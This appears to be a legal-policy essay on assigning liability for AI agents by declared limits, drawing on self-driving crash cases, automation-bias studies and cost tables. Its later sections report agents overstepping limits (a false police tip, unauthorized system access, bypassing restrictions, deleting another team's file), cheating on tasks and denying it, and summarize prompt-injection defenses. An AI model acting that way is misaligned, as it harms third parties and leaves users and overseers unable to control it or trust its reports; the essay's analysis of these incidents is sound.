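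Medicine provides clearer error-detection rates. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists, who knew they were taking part in a study, to assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

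Rare errors are even harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment modeled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In the running example, the agent makes a dangerous mistake in about one chemical order in 20,000. The hotel's reviewer sees 24 chemical orders a year and will almost certainly never come across such a mistake.

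The earlier estimates were based on reviewers catching two-thirds of dangerous mistakes. If they catch only one-third, reviewing chemical orders avoids $60 of harm per hotel each year and costs $60 in staff time, so it only breaks even. The developer's automatic hazard check then becomes worth its $300,000 annual cost even if every customer reviews every order, because it would prevent about $400,000 of harm. Accounting realistically for human attention therefore shifts some of the duty of care from the user to the developer.

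### Whom do people blame?

Jurors may still blame a human supervisor who fails to take over. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to allocate blame for hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. A primary and a secondary driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggested that national safety rules might work better.

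In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues tested whether people make allowances for a driver who had little chance of avoiding the crash. Participants recognized that partial automation had made the driver less able to avoid it, but still blamed the driver most. This suggests that expert testimony about takeover times might change what jurors believe about the driver without changing whom they blame.

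Research on AI assistants complicates this a little. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared car warning systems that used AI with ones that didn't. Participants gave the AI systems some of the responsibility, even though they regarded both kinds as tools. But a court can't order software to pay, and it isn't clear that people who blame an AI would transfer that blame to its developer.

The closest thing to a test on jurors is another medical study, in which Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50 percent when the AI had also missed it.

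If this carries over to agents, a developer can reduce its share of the blame by having its agent raise many warnings and approval requests. Each one that a user dismisses becomes evidence against the user, even if there were too many for anyone to read carefully. A court should ask how many warnings and requests the user received and how many mattered.

Unlike jurors, the people in these experiments read only a short story. They didn't hear days of evidence about what a company knew or deliberate with 11 others, so their answers shouldn't be used to predict any particular verdict. But the experiments suggest that an injured person's lawyers have to work harder to hold a developer responsible when a careless human was nearby.

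### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame when a complex system fails, even if the operator had very little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it. Elish calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

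One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts emphasized their errors much more than the misleading panel.

Unlike ordinary scapegoating, a moral crumple zone can arise without anyone planning it. A company that keeps a person "in the loop" for good safety reasons may still end up with someone who is formally in charge but unable to help in practice. Operators can still be at fault, however. In the two best-known court cases about automated driving, the human had clearly behaved badly.

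### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

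Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, outside the system's declared limits. The owner's manual warned that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was meant only for fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road with little lighting, and people often walk along or stop beside it. But Tesla's software let drivers use Autopilot there, and only restricted the cruise control to 45 miles an hour. McGee overrode that restriction by pressing the accelerator, and the dashboard then showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake.

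Tesla's publicity had made much broader claims than its manual. A Tesla commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, although he also said Tesla would need to detect hands on the wheel for at least six more months. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements. His beliefs came from information in the car and, probably, from online videos, one of which showed Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

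McGee admitted that watching for stop signs was his job, but testified that he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 46 meters from the Tahoe.

Tesla also had reason to know how McGee drove. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final trip he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

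Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the design and warning claims go ahead (Stempel, 2025). She wrote that McGee's admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible, and that Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in a manual that drivers read on a touchscreen.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share a little over $42 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Comparative fault reduced only the compensation, so punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. McGee had settled separately, and Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according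 to Fortune (2025).

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because emergency braking at the time was designed to avoid hitting the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. The sensor readings came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car. Of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only one, a hands-free Cadillac, restricted the system to mapped roads. Tesla also warned that such verdicts would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, since any feature might embolden a few reckless drivers.

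Tesla's best argument is about causation. People had crashed at that intersection without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that his phone might have distracted him anyway. But one of those experts, Mary Cummings, thought that changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day. The lockout theory seems stronger than the one based on automatic braking, because locking out a driver with 23 strikeouts wouldn't have required new sensors.

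Tesla also emphasized that McGee's hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. That helps to show that he was in control, but it may also hurt Tesla. He passed the monitoring system's test while groping on the floor for his phone, which shows how little the system could detect.

Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups oppose any duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also supported Tesla, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court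 to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $127 million.

If the verdict stands, it will be a warning to developers who publish a limit and then let customers ignore it. The manual excluded Card Sound Road, but Tesla could have made the software exclude it too. The jury still put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, which is consistent with the blame experiments. But his conduct was bad enough that an unbiased jury might have done the same.

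### The safety driver in Tempe

A year before the Key Largo crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and never recognized her as a pedestrian. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and relied on the operator for emergencies. It had also stopped using a second operator in each car a few months before the crash.

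The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about operators' complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Tempe fits Elish's idea better than Key Largo does. Uber had designed the system, set the staffing and switched off a backup, but only the operator got a criminal record. Uber did pay a settlement to members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury ever divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez. Vasquez was in a weaker moral position than an ordinary car owner, since watching the road was her whole job. But people are bad at spending hours watching a machine that rarely needs help.

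### Widen and Koopman's proposal for the "awkward middle"

In both crashes, a computer did much of the driving while the law expected a human to supervise it. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, propose a state statute for this situation in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). They worry that if courts have to work out the rules case by case, the results will be slow and inconsistent, and that manufacturers could use the complexity of shared control to avoid liability.

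Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* starts from a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". Under their proposal, a jury could find the Computer Driver negligent whenever it drives less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be liable for that negligence. An injured person could then argue that the car ran a stop sign, as she would against a human driver, without needing an expert to find the flaw in its software.

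The statute would distinguish four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. A person who drives in conventional mode is responsible as usual, while the computer is responsible in autonomous mode. Supervisory mode, which would cover a system like Autopilot, is more difficult. The human must intervene when a reasonable person would know to, but the car must also monitor the human effectively. McGee would still bear a good deal of the blame under these rules. His 23 strikeouts would also count against Tesla, because they suggest its monitoring wasn't working.

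When a car in autonomous mode asks a human to take over, the manufacturer stays responsible for long enough to give that person a realistic chance to understand the situation and act. This prevents the manufacturer from avoiding liability by having the software hand over control just before a crash.

Choosing the length of that period is hard. An average takeover time would be too short, because many drivers would still be reacting when it ran out. Even ten seconds might be too short for a driver who looks up from a film to find a complicated junction. A fixed period lets everyone know in advance when responsibility moves. A flexible one would be fairer in individual cases, but would bring back the uncertainty that the statute was meant to remove. A reasonable compromise is a fixed minimum that courts can extend when the situation was unusually confusing.

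Making somebody else liable for the ten seconds after a request seems unlikely to cause many drivers to ignore it, as manufacturers could object, because the driver is sitting in the car that might crash. A more serious problem is that manufacturers could issue requests too readily to make the ten seconds start sooner. Drivers would get used to false alarms and stop taking requests seriously. The statute could discourage this by counting needless requests as evidence that the Computer Driver was negligent.

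It is also unclear who should be liable when the driver grabs the wheel early. Ending the maker's responsibility at that moment would be simple, but Wang and Zhou's data suggest that the car may be closest to a collision a second or so later. A driver who takes over in an emergency the computer created, and fails to avoid a crash, shouldn't bear all the blame. Britain's immunity for users-in-charge already reflects this reasoning in criminal cases.

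A broader objection is that comparing each maneuver with a careful human's could penalize a system that is safer overall. An automated car might prevent a hundred crashes that humans would have caused and still cause one that a human would have avoided. Widen and Koopman's rule would make the manufacturer pay for that one. But the law treats people the same way, since a driver with a clean 30-year record still has to pay for a crash she carelessly causes. If the car is much safer, its maker should have far fewer claims to pay.

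## How far does the driving comparison apply to AI agents?

Driving laws can tie responsibility to a car's limits because investigators can usually tell whether the car was driving itself under its permitted conditions. *Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale that would help courts do something similar for AI agents. Interface published an expanded version the next year.

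### Five levels of autonomy

An agent's level on this scale depends on the range of tasks it handles, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and websites it can reach. A simple agent might control household appliances. An agent at Level 5 works out its own steps toward a broad goal, with open access to the web and little human involvement.

| Level | Who controls the agent | Who is mainly liable | Is strict liability suitable? |
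|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The user, who closely oversees a few narrow tasks | The user | Probably not |
| 3 | The user, for instance by approving payments | The user, or shifting toward the developer | Probably not |
| 4 | Mostly the agent, within checks such as a list of permitted sites | Shifting toward the developer | Depends on how well the checks reduce the risk |
| 5 | The agent, with few chances for anyone to intervene | The developer | Possibly |

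Level 3 has two entries for liability because Interface says in one passage that the user is liable and in another that liability is in transition. "Developer" here means every company that built part of the agent, from the model to the scaffolding. Interface would often hold these companies jointly responsible, since a victim can't tell which of them had control.

A court would use the scale to decide how much care to expect from each side, though the scale wouldn't change the law by itself. A user who watches every step would therefore have to catch more mistakes than one who sees only the result.

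The comparison with cars is imperfect because the levels measure different things. A car's level reflects what its manufacturer designed it to do safely without help, and British authorization requires evidence that it can. An agent's level reflects only how little the user controls it, so an incompetent agent could reach Level 5 if all its approvals were switched off. Users can also change an agent's level themselves. The purchasing agent is roughly at Level 3 while the hotel's staff review every order, and it moves up when the hotel switches off reviews and raises the cap. If less control always meant less liability, the hotel would reduce its liability by weakening its safeguards.

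Interface recognizes this danger, warning that users might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents, believing someone else will pay. It says users should still have to choose and oversee their agents with care. A simpler rule would rate the agent at the level the developer declared it fit for, and hold users responsible for harm caused by exceeding that level. The hotel would then be responsible for harm caused by switching off reviews, unless the developer had promoted that as a normal way to use the agent.

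Interface has other reservations about the comparison. Britain authorizes self-driving cars, but agents have no equivalent process, so users have to judge for themselves whether an agent is safe, and developers have to document its abilities clearly. Researchers also don't yet know how to measure autonomy, because it depends on an agent's tools and its interaction with people as well as on the model. And there was little evidence of whether the British rules work, since nobody was yet using self-driving cars under them.

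The legal precedent is also weaker than Interface suggests. It describes manufacturers as directly liable for offenses that arise from the way a car drives, but the British Act exposes them to regulatory sanctions instead.

### Cars and agents compared

| | Automated car in Britain | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving | Whatever the user asks and the tools allow |
| Limits | Roads, speeds and weather | Often words, such as "sensitive" |
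| Responsible company | One authorized entity | Model maker, product builder and deployer |
| Typical harm | Injury and damaged property | Lost money, data or time |
| Prior approval | From the government | None comparable |

British regulators can judge a self-driving car by ordinary traffic law, which already covers most of what a car can do wrong. No similar code covers AI agent tasks such as restocking a hotel or getting someone a speaking slot at Davos. The comparison works better for a narrow agent, such as a purchasing agent that can only order from an approved catalog, because a court can list most of the ways it might go wrong.

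A car has sensors for rain and speed, so it can alert its driver when conditions fall outside its limits, as German law requires. An AI agent that mustn't handle "sensitive company data" has to judge what is sensitive, using the same model whose reliability is in doubt.

In Britain, an authorized self-driving car has one company that must answer to the regulator. An agent's behavior may change because the model's maker releases an update, even if the company that built the agent has changed nothing. Agents can also hand work to other companies' agents. Interface notes that deployers often bear the legal burden because they have less bargaining power when the contracts are written. Legislators could copy the British approach by naming one responsible company for each agent, most naturally the one that sells the finished product, and letting it recover money from the others.

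The victim must still know that an agent was involved. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her and can usually identify it, but a supplier may never learn that a purchasing agent agreed with others to underpay it. Interface therefore suggests labels or identification numbers for agents.

Compulsory motor insurance works partly because crashes are obvious and courts know how to value injuries. AI agents seem to do mostly smaller and less visible harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. About 41 percent involved no real damage, 38 percent a recoverable loss, and 3.4 percent irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them. They come largely from sites that programmers use, so they probably miss many third parties, who may not know what happened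 to them. But they suggest that a simple copy of motor insurance, which might cover only bodily injury, would leave out most of what goes wrong.

**Prior approval.** In Britain the government decides where a car may drive itself, whereas an AI agent's developer writes the agent's limits. Germany's system description, which the manufacturer writes, is therefore a closer precedent. Writing their own limits also gives developers some incentive to make them very narrow. But German manufacturers also need official approval for the car itself. Interface asks whether Level 5 agents should need authorization for high-risk or open-ended work. Without authorization, a court would have to decide after the harm whether the declared limits were reasonable.

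### Agents that leave their limits without being asked

A car usually leaves its operational design domain because conditions change, as when snow starts to fall, or because it fails to recognize them. An agent may also leave its limits because it can't finish the job inside them. This difference is the hardest to fit into the driving analogy because the agent leaves its limits by trying to do what the user wants.

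Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples from the company's own tests and everyday work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents it disclosed earlier that year.

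The detailed cases arose from ordinary jobs such as searching the web and collecting data, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which the model can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases show that this happens, but not how often.

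In the best-known case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. On July 18 the model came to a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things or submitting "anything destructive". The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. The tip ended up in spam, and the police didn't investigate it.

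Anthropic was both developer and user here, but suppose a customer had written those instructions. The customer would argue that a false tip is destructive because it could mislead detectives and distress a grieving family. The developer would reply that "destructive" normally means deleting or damaging something, and that the customer could have banned the agent from submitting forms. Both readings are reasonable, and no sensor data could settle which is right. Negligence would be easier to judge, because anyone who sends an agent to random live websites should expect it to submit something it shouldn't.

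Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries might have prevented some of its cases. But it notes that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic classifiers.

Britain's rule for cars would give a sensible result when the purchasing agent gets around its cap through the manager's browser. A user-in-charge who hasn't interfered with the car generally stays immune when the car leaves its authorized conditions. The hotel hadn't interfered with the agent, so the developer would be responsible for the order. The frolic rule for employees would not excuse the hotel, since the agent was still doing its job.

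The British rule works less well when the hotel switches off reviews. The hotel would be excused even though it removed the safeguard itself, because using a switch that the developer provided is hardly interference. This problem doesn't arise with cars because drivers aren't given a switch that turns off the limits.

A Level 4 car that reaches the edge of its domain brings itself to a safe stop. An agent could likewise stop and report to the user whenever a tool rejects an action. This would have prevented the $12,000 order, and testers can check in advance whether an agent does it. Stopping can still cause harm, for example if the agent has paid for a hotel room but not yet confirmed the booking.

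### How often do agents break the rules?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts an agent as cheating if it takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, where models search for a hidden piece of data within set limits, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

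Newer models vary much more. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

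| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

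The scores don't show how likely a customer's agent is to break its limits, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to measure this behavior. An agent that confuses two cleaning products by mistake isn't cheating. Insurers can count crash claims per million miles, but nobody has comparable figures for agents at work.

The scores could still matter in court. Under the risk-utility test, an injured person has to point to a better design. A company that built its agent on a model with a 63 percent cheating rate would then have to explain why it hadn't chosen one with a rate near 1 percent. Cost might justify that choice for an agent that sorts photographs, but hardly for one that buys acid. The scores also weaken any claim that the behavior was unforeseeable.

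### Which limits can be tested?

A limit is testable if someone with complete records can decide whether the agent stayed within it, without asking what anyone meant.

| Limit | Testable? |
|---|---|
| Spend no more than $5,000 a day | Yes, by adding up the orders |
| Use only these 12 suppliers' websites | Yes, from the addresses the agent visited |
| Get a manager's approval before ordering chemicals | Yes, although this can't establish that the manager read the order |
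| Don't enter sensitive data | Partly, since software can recognize a card number but not every trade secret |
| Don't submit anything destructive | No, because it depends on the consequences |
| Act responsibly | No |

Lists of forbidden actions tend to have gaps, as the police form showed, so a list of permitted actions is safer. If Anthropic had allowed the model only to read pages and follow links, the rule would have excluded the tip form without anyone thinking of police websites. It would also have excluded many of the tasks Anthropic wanted the model to try. Customers will face the same tradeoff between a tight limit and a useful agent.

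Vague limits can still be useful. Courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", and they can consider afterward whether a developer trained an agent well enough to act responsibly. But a vague limit can't serve as an operational design domain, because neither the hotel nor the developer would know in advance when responsibility had shifted between them. A law that ties liability to declared limits should therefore count only the testable ones, and leave the rest to negligence and product liability.

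### Enforcing limits in software

Once a limit is testable, software outside the model can often enforce it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simple language for writing such limits as rules. Each rule names an event that triggers a check, the condition to check, and the response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person. For the purchasing agent, a rule could hold any order for a product with a hazard label until a manager approves it. AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe runs by agents that write and execute code.

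The researchers also tried the language on automated driving, where their rules kept the cars within the traffic laws tested. When an AI model wrote the rules, they worked in only five of eight scenarios. So even in driving, where the law is already written down, deciding what a rule should be may be harder than enforcing it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that protects agents against hidden instructions. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program before the agent reads any outside material. It then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every action. In a standard set of tests, it completed 77 percent of tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system.

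This would stop a supplier's catalog page from adding new steps to the hotel's order. It might not stop the page from describing acid as a mild cleaner, because the agent has to take product descriptions from the catalog. The hazard check would be more useful here if it used a source other than the supplier.

It also matters where the software enforces the limit. The purchasing agent's developer put the $5,000 cap in the ordering tool, so the cap didn't apply on the supplier's website. A limit on the payment card would have applied to purchases made through either one.

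Yao would make measures like these part of the developer's duty of care. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent should verify its constraints, disclose uncertainty, check with the user while it works, and keep a log that investigators can use. A developer that omitted all of these measures would find it hard to argue that its agent was reasonably designed.

### What the log must record

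A few facts from a car's recorder can settle many disputes. An agent's log has to cover much more, because the agent's limits can change and its instructions are in ordinary language. Resolving each of the four versions of the acid-cleaner accident depends on a different part of the log.

| What happened | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| The agent confused two products | The hotel's request, and what the reviewer saw before approving the order |
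| The hotel loosened the limits | Who changed each setting, when, and what warning appeared |
| The agent got around its cap | The refused order and every action that followed |
| A supplier planted instructions | The catalog page exactly as the agent read it |

The log should also record which versions of the model and the declared limits were in effect that day, since developers can change both without the customer noticing.

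Recording what people told the agent is as important as recording what it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A record of Claude's actions alone would look like a deliberate break-in because it would omit the false information that the people running the test had given the model.

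Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5, where the circumstances were different. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. A court dividing responsibility would want to know how clearly the instructions stated that scope.

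The agent's own explanation is poor evidence. The Next Web reports that most of the models AISI caught cheating didn't admit it when asked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, classes 25 as involving both overreach and deception. So the software around the agent should write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

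Even a complete log is useful only if someone can find the relevant entry. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for hacking incidents, but missed a set that contained one of the four incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't find the false police tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, probably nobody would have known where the tip came from.

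Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that better records can solve the problem. They argue that a user and an agent influence each other so much during a task that nobody can reliably separate their contributions, and that courts should therefore use strict liability or no-fault compensation instead of trying to decide who caused the harm. This argument is persuasive for vague goals but less so for testable limits. If a user tells an agent to make $1 million and it does something reckless, a court might not be able to tell whose idea it was, even with a perfect log. With a $12,000 order, a court can see that the cap was $5,000 and that the hotel hadn't changed it, without separating everyone's influence on the order.

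### Who should pay if the record is missing?

Courts have long drawn conclusions from missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

Modern rules are often narrower. When a party to an American federal case loses electronic records it should have preserved, the judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. That rule doesn't help if the agent never kept a log. Under the EU's new product liability directive, courts presume a defect when a developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, but a developer may answer that it has nothing to disclose. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems,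 which probably don't include an agent that buys cleaning supplies.

A better rule would place the loss on whichever company controlled the missing record. If the developer ran the logging and can't produce the settings history, the court should presume that the hotel left the limits alone. If the hotel switched off logging or deleted its copy, the court should presume that the hotel loosened them. Either company could rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as emails or the supplier's records. The burned guest should be able to collect from either company in the meantime, since she didn't control the log.

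The rule needs a time limit, because logs are expensive to keep and may contain passwords or guests' personal details. Germany's limits for driving records, six months ordinarily and three years after an accident, would be a reasonable starting point. A company that deleted its logs on schedule, before anyone had reported a problem, shouldn't face a presumption against it. If the agent never had a log, the developer should bear the loss, because it decided what the agent would record and the hotel could hardly have added one.

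## Would liability tied to declared limits make developers safer?

Under a rule that ties liability to declared limits, the developer pays for harm its agent causes inside those limits, and the user pays for harm from taking the agent outside them. Nobody has to prove that either company was careless or that the agent was defective. The rule's closest precedent is the system description that German manufacturers write for their automated cars.

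The harm has to result from breaking the limit. Suppose the hotel raises its purchasing agent's cap to $25,000, and the agent then confuses two products in a $3,000 order that the staff reviewed. The developer should still pay for the resulting burn, because the higher cap did not contribute to it.

The rule should also make the developer pay when an agent exceeds its limits without being asked to, as the hotel's purchasing agent did when it got around its cap through an open browser session. Otherwise, the developer would owe less the more often its agent exceeded its limits. If the user contributed to the harm, for instance by giving the agent a password that the developer had told customers to withhold, a court could divide the loss by comparative fault.

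All of this concerns which company bears the loss in the end. The burned guest should still be able to claim from either one.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells an agent that runs loading machinery in warehouses. An accident would injure a visiting truck driver and cost $100,000. The developer can add a safeguard for $2,000, and the user can review the agent's plans for $1,500. Buyers can't tell before they buy whether an agent has the safeguard. The figures are invented and apply to one deployment.

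| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| User's review only | $1,500 | 7% | $7,000 | $8,500 |
| Developer's safeguard only | $2,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Both | $3,500 | 2% | $2,000 | $5,500 |

The best outcome is for both companies to take care. Whether they do depends on who pays for accidents.

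**Only the user is liable.** The user reviews the plans, because spending $1,500 reduces its expected damages by $3,000. The developer leaves out the safeguard, because it pays for no accidents and can't charge more for a feature that buyers can't see. The total cost is $8,500.

**Only the developer is liable, and it can't use the user's fault as a defense.** The developer adds the safeguard because spending $2,000 reduces its expected damages by $6,000. The user has no reason to spend $1,500 on reviews. The total cost is $6,000.

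**Liability follows the declared limits, and review is one of the conditions.** A user that skipped the review would be outside the limits and face $4,000 in expected damages, so the user spends $1,500 on the review. The developer pays for accidents that happen despite the review. The safeguard reduces those expected damages from $7,000 to $2,000, so the developer adds it. The total cost is $5,500.

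The tied rule beats simple developer liability by only $500, and even that depends on the review being worth its cost. Suppose reviewers miss more than expected, so that with the safeguard in place a review only reduces the chance of an accident from 4 percent to 3 percent. The review then costs $1,500 but prevents only $1,000 of expected harm. Users would still do it to avoid $4,000 in expected damages, and the total cost would be $6,500, more than under simple developer liability. This could easily happen, because people are bad at catching rare errors. Courts should therefore enforce a declared condition only if following it would plausibly prevent more harm than it costs.

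Ordinary negligence law would also produce the $5,500 result if courts knew all these figures, because a court would find either company careless if it omitted its precaution. But courts rarely know what a safeguard would have cost or prevented. Under the tied rule, they mostly need to know what the limits were and whether the user kept to them, which is easier to establish if the limits are testable.

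### What if the developer declares too little?

The main weakness of the rule is that the developer writes the limits. The safeguard saves it $5,000 in expected damages when customers stay inside the limits, but nothing when they go outside. If *s* is the share of use inside the limits, the developer adds the safeguard only if

5,000 × *s* > 2,000

which means that *s* must be more than 40 percent.

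Suppose the developer declares the agent fit for only 30 percent of what customers do with it. The safeguard would then save the developer only $1,500, so the developer leaves it out. Customers still do their reviews, because they now pay for most accidents. The total cost returns to $8,500, the same as when only users are liable.

| | Limits cover all use, with safeguard | Limits cover 30% of use, no safeguard |
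|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguard and expected damages | $4,000 | $2,100 |
| User's reviews and expected damages | $1,500 | $6,400 |
| Total | $5,500 | $8,500 |

If prices reflect the developer's costs, the agent with narrow limits is $1,900 cheaper to buy but costs the user $4,900 more afterward. A buyer who understood this would choose the agent with broad limits.

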